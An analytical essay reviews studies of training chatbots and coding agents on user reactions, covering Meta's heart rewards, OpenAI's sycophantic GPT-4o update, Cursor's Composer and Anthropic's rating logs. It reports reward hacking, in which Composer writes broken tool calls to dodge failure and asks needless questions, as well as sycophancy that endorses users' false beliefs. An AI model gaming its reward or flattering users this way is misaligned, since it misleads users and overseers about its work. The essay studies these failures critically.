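A company with millions of users can train a product on their real reactions instead of simulated ones. It can then run an A/B test, giving different versions to randomly chosen users and comparing the results. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each described training on user reactions. All three companies reported their own results and decided which to publish. Meta and Cursor were presenting methods they recommend, while OpenAI was explaining a mistake.

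### Hearts as a reward

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their training signal partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to come back. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on a new user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already liked it may have both given more hearts and stayed longer.

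The team built a set of one million replies, of which 100,000 had hearts. At the usual rate, collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million replies. The team then trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart, based on the reply and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Given one new reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

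These users judged one reply at a time, unlike the passenger who compares two rides. Han and colleagues used a public collection of paired replies to test how much information this loses. They kept one reply from each pair, labelled it good if people had preferred it to the other and bad if they hadn't, and trained a reward model on the labels. Its accuracy at picking the better reply in new pairs was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full comparisons. But a bad label in that test meant someone had preferred the other reply, whereas in Meta's data, a reply without a heart may have annoyed the user or pleased her without prompting a reaction.

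### Three weights on the same signal

Han and colleagues argue that annotators may not share users' priorities, but they still used annotators' labels alongside users' reactions. Two reward models trained on the labels scored helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. The heart model, trained on users' reactions, had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training favoured the one with the highest score.

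The researchers then released the three versions to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts for each. The rates of heart reactions in this table come from that A/B test, and the helpfulness and safety results come from separate tests.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies (approximate) | Average helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety tests | Wrong refusals | Replies containing "bye" |
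|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The researchers calculated a range of 0.7% to 19% for the first figure. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because their calculation treats every prompt as independent although many came from the same people. The 28% increase is much more certain.

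By the researchers' figures, helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. The larger fall is 0.25 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β at 1, annotators would prefer the old version's reply about 56% of the time and the new version's about 44%.

The share of unsafe replies rose by more than a percentage point in both versions, although the weight on safety stayed the same. The heart model's penalty on valid refusals may have contributed. Han and colleagues tried filtering out the examples that taught it this penalty, but this made little difference. They kept the examples and relied on the safety reward to compensate. Based on the table, it appears to have done so only partly. They still describe the chatbot as maintaining helpfulness and safety.

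### What a correlation of 0.95 means

The heart model predicted users' reactions well. Han and colleagues used it to score replies to the same 10,000 prompts from ten versions of the chatbot, then compared each version's average score with the change in how often users gave hearts in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, and they suggest that the company could use the score to hold back versions that users would like less. But nobody had directly trained those ten versions to score highly on the heart model, and in Tien and colleagues' simulations, accurate reward models failed when agents were trained to score highly on them.

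The two versions trained on hearts are a better test. Their average scores on the heart model rose by 18% and 33%, and the rates at which users gave them hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The scores may have begun to overstate the improvement, though two versions are too few to be sure. Real users did give more hearts, so the scores did not fail the way the score did for the robot arm that folded up and spun. It is still doubtful how well hearts measure whether the chatbot helped.

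People often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and to ask roughly half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the version with the largest weight kept saying goodbye.

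These farewells probably explain little of the 28%. If each additional goodbye doubled the chance of a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase may have come from a more cheerful tone, which the researchers found by reading replies and using a program that measures sentiment. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The new tone may have served people looking for company better. But the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it could also reward cheerful answers that were wrong.

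The increase in hearts is also too small to support the original argument about people coming back. If the earlier figures refer to hearts per reply, an increase from 0.1% to 0.128% would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%, even if giving hearts caused people to stay.

Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high, which should stop the chatbot from earning anything by saying goodbye before the user has finished. For now, they recommend trying several weights and choosing a modest one. The weight of 0.1 avoided the repeated farewells and most of the loss in helpfulness, but not the increase in unsafe replies.

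### A more cautious use of user signals at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how another Meta team trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted people to use the characters on more days and to use them more on those days. It trained its main reward model on annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging.

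The researchers also tried to predict five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up, and used them only as extra scores when choosing which replies to include in the training data. Nie and colleagues consider such predictions unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and say that how to use them effectively there is an open research question.

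A model trained to predict users' reactions can misjudge individual replies for four reasons. Users often ignore a clarifying question and give their thumbs-up to the final answer, so the model favours long answers over questions. They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, so the model can predict reactions well by recognising the topic. The model also gives too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed earlier and too little to the latest reply.

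The biases towards final answers and pleasantries are more dangerous than those from the topic or the user's earlier mood, because they favour some replies over others. A score that depended only on topic or earlier mood would be the same for every possible reply, so the chatbot couldn't learn from it which reply to choose.

This paper appeared after the one on hearts, but it concerns a different product and describes models that Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025, so it does not show that the company changed its mind. The two methods are also more alike than they sound, since both trained a chatbot on the best of several replies. The main difference is that the heart model had its own share of the training, whereas the character team added user signals to a ranking based mainly on annotators' judgments.

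The team had its worst setback with version 12, despite learning from annotators. During training, a reward model based on real users' conversations scored the new replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but a second one, based on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, the number of days people used the characters hardly changed, and how much they used them fell by 2.9%. The replies also contained far more emojis. This case resembles reward misidentification more closely than the hearts do, because the learned score rose while the reactions it was meant to increase did not.

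The team now treats disagreement between its two reward models as a warning and tries to keep such preference rates below 65%. Versions 13 to 15 did better, though one failure is little evidence for setting the limit at exactly 65%. Emoji use has another cause, which changing the reward may not fix. When the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model in a separate experiment, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of the earlier conversation.

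Users still strongly influence these characters. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both measures of use in week-long A/B tests, which the company relies on to judge its training methods. These tests are slower than rewarding every reply for a predicted reaction, and they give people time to notice problems. But they still favour whatever keeps users talking, and a week is too short to show whether users will later regret the time they spent.

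### How ChatGPT became too agreeable

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the company's most detailed explanation of what happened.

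ChatGPT's training combines several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably increased it by favouring agreeable answers.

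OpenAI's account gives no weights, but invented ones can show how individually harmless changes add up. Suppose a candid answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main signal but loses by 2 points on the others. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the others share 0.2, the candid answer wins by (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 2) = 0.4. Moving 0.05 of weight from the main signal to the others reduces that lead to 0.25, so a test of that change alone would find no problem. After three such changes, the main signal's weight is 0.65 and the flattering answer wins by 0.05.

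OpenAI's two posts differ on how new it was to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes this as an ordinary part of the company's work. The post published three days later says the update introduced an additional reward based on the ratings. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, but neither post explains this.

### Why the tests favoured the update

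Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test of the new version with a small number of users. These tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers and how much people use ChatGPT. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on these measures, so a good result was weak evidence that the training had improved it. OpenAI says its other tests also generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

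Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it each day. The company released it even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

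OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. Both accounts can be true only if that discussion stayed outside the formal tests. Either way, people who knew what to look for had warned the company, and it chose to trust the users' ratings.

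Many users complained as soon as the update reached everyone. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The A/B test probably missed this reaction because it averaged people's responses to their own conversations. After the release, people could compare answers with each other and try deliberately bad ideas. Users who hated the flattery could also attract attention even if they were too few to change the average much.

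Users' complaints forced OpenAI to address the most extreme flattery, but milder flattery remained in the default product. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, however, that it was among the versions that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. The company kept it partly because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

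### What OpenAI has said about feedback since

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. These measures reduce the influence of ratings on the decision to release a model, but they do not determine how much ratings should influence its training.

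The company has been much less specific about training. Its first post about the update said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published in August, says the company has changed how it uses feedback and is working on better measures of long-term usefulness. None of these three posts says whether thumbs ratings are still part of the reward.

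The August post also says that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This measure would not have stopped the April update if, as employees told the *New York Times*, users returned to that version more often. People may come back because an assistant solved their problem or because it keeps flattering them.

User feedback can also make a correction harder to keep. GPT-5, released in August 2025, agreed with users less readily and challenged delusional ideas, but some people found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI lets people choose among several personalities, including a friendly one,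 but people harmed by flattery may be especially likely to choose it.

Companies can also use feedback to find mistakes without turning it into a reward. For example, OpenAI tested GPT 5.5 for false statements using real conversations that users had flagged, according to *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi's review of the model's safety report. Someone still has to check what the model got wrong, but a flag can show where to look even when it is a poor measure of the answer's quality.

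### A coding agent retrained every five hours

Cursor makes software for programmers, including Composer, an AI agent that edits code. Engineers usually train such agents on simulated coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it, so they also train Composer on what real users do.

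In each round, the company collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) from people's work with the current version. It converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the agent and tests whether the new version has become significantly worse. If the results are good, the company releases it. A round takes about five hours, so the data come almost entirely from the version the company is about to update. Training on reactions to an older version would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it is useful.

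In an A/B test of one version, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The agent also responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users or the margin of error. Faster responses might have made people less likely to complain, so the figures do not separate the effect of better code from the effect of speed.

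A code edit that stays in place is better evidence than a heart on a chatbot's reply, because a programmer can run the code and has a reason to remove it if it fails. But an edit may also remain because nobody has looked at it again. The agent can also receive fewer complaints by avoiding difficult work.

### Broken calls and convenient questions

Composer learned two ways to avoid difficult work. One was to write broken requests to the tools it uses to read files and run commands. The company at first discarded attempts with broken requests from the training data, so these attempts could not receive a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to write broken requests on tasks where it was likely to fail.

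Suppose a successful task earns 1 point and a failed one loses 1. If the agent has a 30% chance of success, attempting the task averages −0.4 points, so the agent does better by making a broken request, which scores 0. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by including broken requests as negative examples. If a broken request also loses 1 point, attempting the task is better whenever the agent has any chance of success.

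Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so its other trick was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This was harder to distinguish from good behaviour, because a question is often the right response to an unclear request. But the reward never discouraged further questions, and the proportion of responses with edits fell sharply. The company noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

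Meta's systems had the opposite bias. The thumbs-up models favoured long answers over clarifying questions, and the chatbot trained on hearts asked fewer follow-up questions. Users of all these systems may have wanted a question when it would help and an answer otherwise. But each reward counted questions differently, and none measured whether the user's request was clear.

### Which failures users can notice

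Jackson and colleagues admit that learning from live users gives an agent more opportunities to exploit its reward. They argue that it also makes cheating harder, because a trick that passes a simulated test is less likely to satisfy people trying to finish their work. They therefore treat each attempt to exploit the reward as a "bug report". They add, correctly, that raising the reward must improve the agent if the reward truly captures what users want, but whether it does is still in doubt.

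Some of the evidence supports them. People used version 12 of Meta's characters less, although a reward model strongly preferred it, and public complaints exposed ChatGPT's flattery within days. A programmer will also notice when an agent fails to open a file or keeps asking unnecessary questions. But the failures she notices can't change the reward if they are left out of the training data, as broken requests were while Cursor was discarding them.

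Other failures appear only across many conversations, because a single clarifying question seems reasonable and so does a single friendly goodbye. Cursor found its problem by tracking how often the agent edited code, and Meta's researchers found theirs by reading replies and counting words. In both cases, employees had to decide what to measure in the behaviour that users supplied.

Users are much less likely to expose a mistake they cannot recognise. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but lets an attacker read other people's passwords. The programmer tests the page and keeps the code, so the agent is rewarded without any feedback from the people whose passwords are exposed. Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour of an edit. If someone discovers the flaw a month later, the company may already have released more than 140 newer versions, some trained on users' approval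 of similar code.

Failures that users enjoy are the hardest to expose. In March 2025, before the April update, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe these emails as one of the first signs of trouble. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of whom had used it for hours every day. This evidence does not establish that training on ratings caused the crises, but it shows that frequent use and sincere praise can accompany serious harm, much as the simulated chatbots gained good ratings by encouraging susceptible users.

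Cursor's argument is therefore more convincing for code that visibly fails than for advice or companionship. It may weaken even for code as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in only every few hours, and hope that judging a complete result will give clearer feedback than judging each edit. That should help when the result can be tested as a whole. But a programmer who returns to thousands of new lines will see fewer of the agent's decisions, and her approval will apply even to those she didn't see.

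## What logs of user ratings show

Press reports about people in crisis can't show how often users approve of conversations that are bad for them, because reporters look for the worst cases. An AI company's records also include ordinary conversations and some users' ratings of them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied such records for Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic at the time.

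Researchers searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. For example, Claude might agree that her neighbours are spying on her, declare her partner toxic, or write the message that ends the relationship. Transcripts rarely show whether the user later regretted any of this, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion.

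### Classifying conversations that nobody read

The conversations came from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations for them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also described what had happened, and a program grouped similar descriptions into summaries for the researchers to read.

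According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs. The rate was 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

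The false beliefs usually began as suspicions users already had. Claude agreed emphatically, and users built on its answers. Users also asked for moral verdicts and for messages they could send word for word.

To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations that users had shared with Anthropic. Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good agreement, but 50 conversations are too few to check how well a model counts rare events. If the two models together had wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the conversations rated severe for beliefs. The small model also wrongly excluded some conversations. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 rated moderate or severe.

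### Ratings and regret

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied a separate collection of 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgments or actions. The paper shows the size of these differences only in a chart, but they can't exceed about 20 percentage points because the baseline is already about 80%.

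Timing may explain part of the difference. The overall share of thumbs-up rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, and the flagged conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025. If they were twice as common from May onwards, their average share of thumbs-up would be about one point above the baseline even if users rated them the same as other conversations in the same month. The researchers found the same pattern in every topic area, but their baseline is an average over the whole period, so this doesn't rule out timing. Still, there is no sign in the ratings that users disliked these conversations.

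Ratings were well below the baseline when users had acted on Claude's advice, for instance by sending a message it wrote, and regretted it. They were also low when users had adopted a moral view from Claude and later disowned it. Anthropic summarized this by saying that people tended to rate conversations poorly when they appeared to have acted on them. But the classifier was instructed to count only users who regretted acting, so it excluded anyone who sent the message and was pleased with the result. The low ratings follow partly from that definition, and they don't show how people who take Claude's advice usually feel afterwards. The evidence on moral views is even weaker, because the researchers could not find a genuine example to test that classifier on.

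Users who had adopted false beliefs were the exception and gave more thumbs-up than the baseline. The instructions did not require regret in these cases, and most of these users kept their false beliefs. The instructions also counted remarks such as "thanks for opening my eyes" as evidence of a changed belief, which made grateful users more likely to be included. But the result is also to be expected, because a user who doesn't know that a belief is false has no reason to mark down the conversation that convinced her. Asking her again a month later would help only if she had found out by then.

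### Would training favour these replies?

This kind of approval does the most damage if developers train on it, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model (their term for a reward model) meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

A language model wrote 3,600 test conversations, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw out a distorting reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger groups of these replies. The share of distorting replies among those selected barely rose or fell as the groups grew, whereas it would have risen if the model had favoured them. The preference model therefore did not favour such replies as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, but a developer could not rely on it to remove them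 either.

Sharma and colleagues print some cases in which the preference model did choose the reply they count as distorting. In one, a parent asks what to do about a three-year-old who is screaming because the television is off. Both replies say to keep it off and suggest similar words to use. The first gives firm instructions and scores 1.25, while the second adds that the parent knows the child best and scores 0.56. Only the first counts as disempowering, though it is hard to see what harm it would do. The researchers acknowledge that the model that graded the replies was inconsistent and sometimes graded identical advice differently because of such phrases alone.

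### Poor judgment or a wish to defer

Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for the high ratings. Short-term approval may be a poor guide to what is good for people in the long run, or people may have a lasting desire to defer. The parent with the screaming child fits the second. The parent asked for a quick decision, the advice was sensible, and the researchers say that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself.

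A wish to defer can't explain why users approve of answers that support false beliefs. A user who asks whether her colleagues are plotting against her wants to know the truth, and she likes the answer because she thinks it is true. The first explanation is much better for beliefs. It also fits the messages that people regretted sending, although signs of regretted actions appeared in only 0.018% of the main sample, or about 270 conversations. The real number is probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to say that its advice was bad.

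When people hand over a decision and don't complain later, the ratings fit both explanations equally well. Approval given straight after an answer may reflect a preference that the conversation helped to form. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use that found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social well-being, so people can value advice that does them no lasting good, though this doesn't show that the advice harms them. A better test would randomly give some users instructions and others help with thinking the decision through, then ask both groups about the decision months later.

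### Who leaves a rating

Because users choose whether to rate a conversation, two kinds of conversation can get different ratings even when users are equally satisfied with both. Suppose ordinary and flagged conversations each satisfy 60% of their users, and 2% of dissatisfied users leave a thumbs-down in either case. If 5% of satisfied users leave a thumbs-up after an ordinary conversation but 10% do after a flagged one, perhaps because it was more emotional, then thumbs-up make up 79% of ratings for ordinary conversations and 88% for flagged ones.

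The logs may also leave out people who were harmed. Submitting a rating sends Anthropic the full conversation, which could deter someone who is ashamed of what happened. A user who stopped using Claude after bad advice leaves no later ratings. The ratings also don't show what a user would have thought of a different reply, since she saw only one.

Changes over time don't solve these problems. In months when mental health made up more of the rated conversations, a larger share of those conversations was also flagged, with a correlation of 0.92. For software, the correlation was −0.92. Any two quantities that both rise over 14 months will be correlated, so these figures don't establish that users are drawn to assistants that tell them what to think about personal matters, though they might be. The researchers say they can't rule out other causes.

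### Complaints in the user's own words

Users also react to answers in their next message. Someone who asks for axis labels on a chart has told the assistant what was missing, which a thumbs-down can't do. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such remarks in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Most of it was negative. When they used a language model to detect feedback in these conversations, it missed 64% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out were not feedback.

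Some users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused, which made praise a risky signal. Liu and colleagues also found that an earlier method, which promotes praised answers and suppresses criticised ones, can make a model worse. They therefore used the content of complaints. They took 1,000 exchanges containing a complaint from each collection and asked a stronger model to write new answers that took the complaints into account. For comparison, the stronger model also answered the original questions from scratch. Training with the content of complaints improved results on MTBench, which has short questions, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

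The lead developer of that earlier method has since replied with a more favourable study. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that feedback is useful but the usual way of evaluating it hides this. They planted 2,000 errors in answers to difficult questions. One error made a database command delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. A language model that had been shown the errors wrote the feedback on them. The researchers also collected 1,000 real complaints. Two models then revised each answer with and without the feedback, and a third judged whether the problem was gone.

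| Problem | Model revising the answer | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Larger | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| Planted error | Smaller | 77.9% | 42.7% |
| Real complaint | Larger | 89% | 70% |
| Real complaint | Smaller | 53% | 26% |

Feedback helped in every case, but the larger model fixed most problems without it, so the title's "can not detect" is too strong. The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. For real complaints, the judge model checked whether a revision had dealt with the complaint, which favors revisions made with the complaint as feedback. Its verdicts on these also agreed only weakly with a human check (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

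Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a judge model choose the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback. They looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, so the judge should have chosen that one. When the larger model had written the revisions, the judge did so 55% of the time with planted errors and 34% with real complaints. When the smaller model had written them, the figures were 81% and 54%. The researchers suggest that a model that can't find an error when revising an answer also tends to miss it when judging one. In a further test, the larger model judged the smaller one's revisions. It was right 88% of the time about errors it could fix without feedback, and 72% about those it could fix only with feedback.

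### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies measured different things, so both can be right. Liu and colleagues trained a model and tested it on new questions, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback on an answer helps repair that answer. A user's complaint about a chart can help a model fix that chart without teaching it much about the next request.

Liu and colleagues' own figures support the criticism of automatic judges. They used a reward model to compare the stronger model's two answers to questions from LMSYS. The reward model gave the higher score to the answer that took the user's complaint into account only 19% of the time when its input left out the complaint, and 48% of the time when its input included it. Hiding the complaint clearly put that answer at a disadvantage, but 48% is still no better than an even split.

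The studies' findings differ on how useful feedback is for training. The newer study does not resolve this because its evidence comes from revised answers, not retrained models. A biased judge might have hidden an improvement on WildBench, but only if it was less biased on MTBench, where the improvement did appear.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also left out complaints that reflected one person's tastes. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Only 48% of the real complaints passed this filter, so the results concern mistakes that any user would want corrected. A personal assistant needs the excluded complaints too, because a judge that isn't given the request for a vegan recipe has no basis for scoring a vegan recipe higher.
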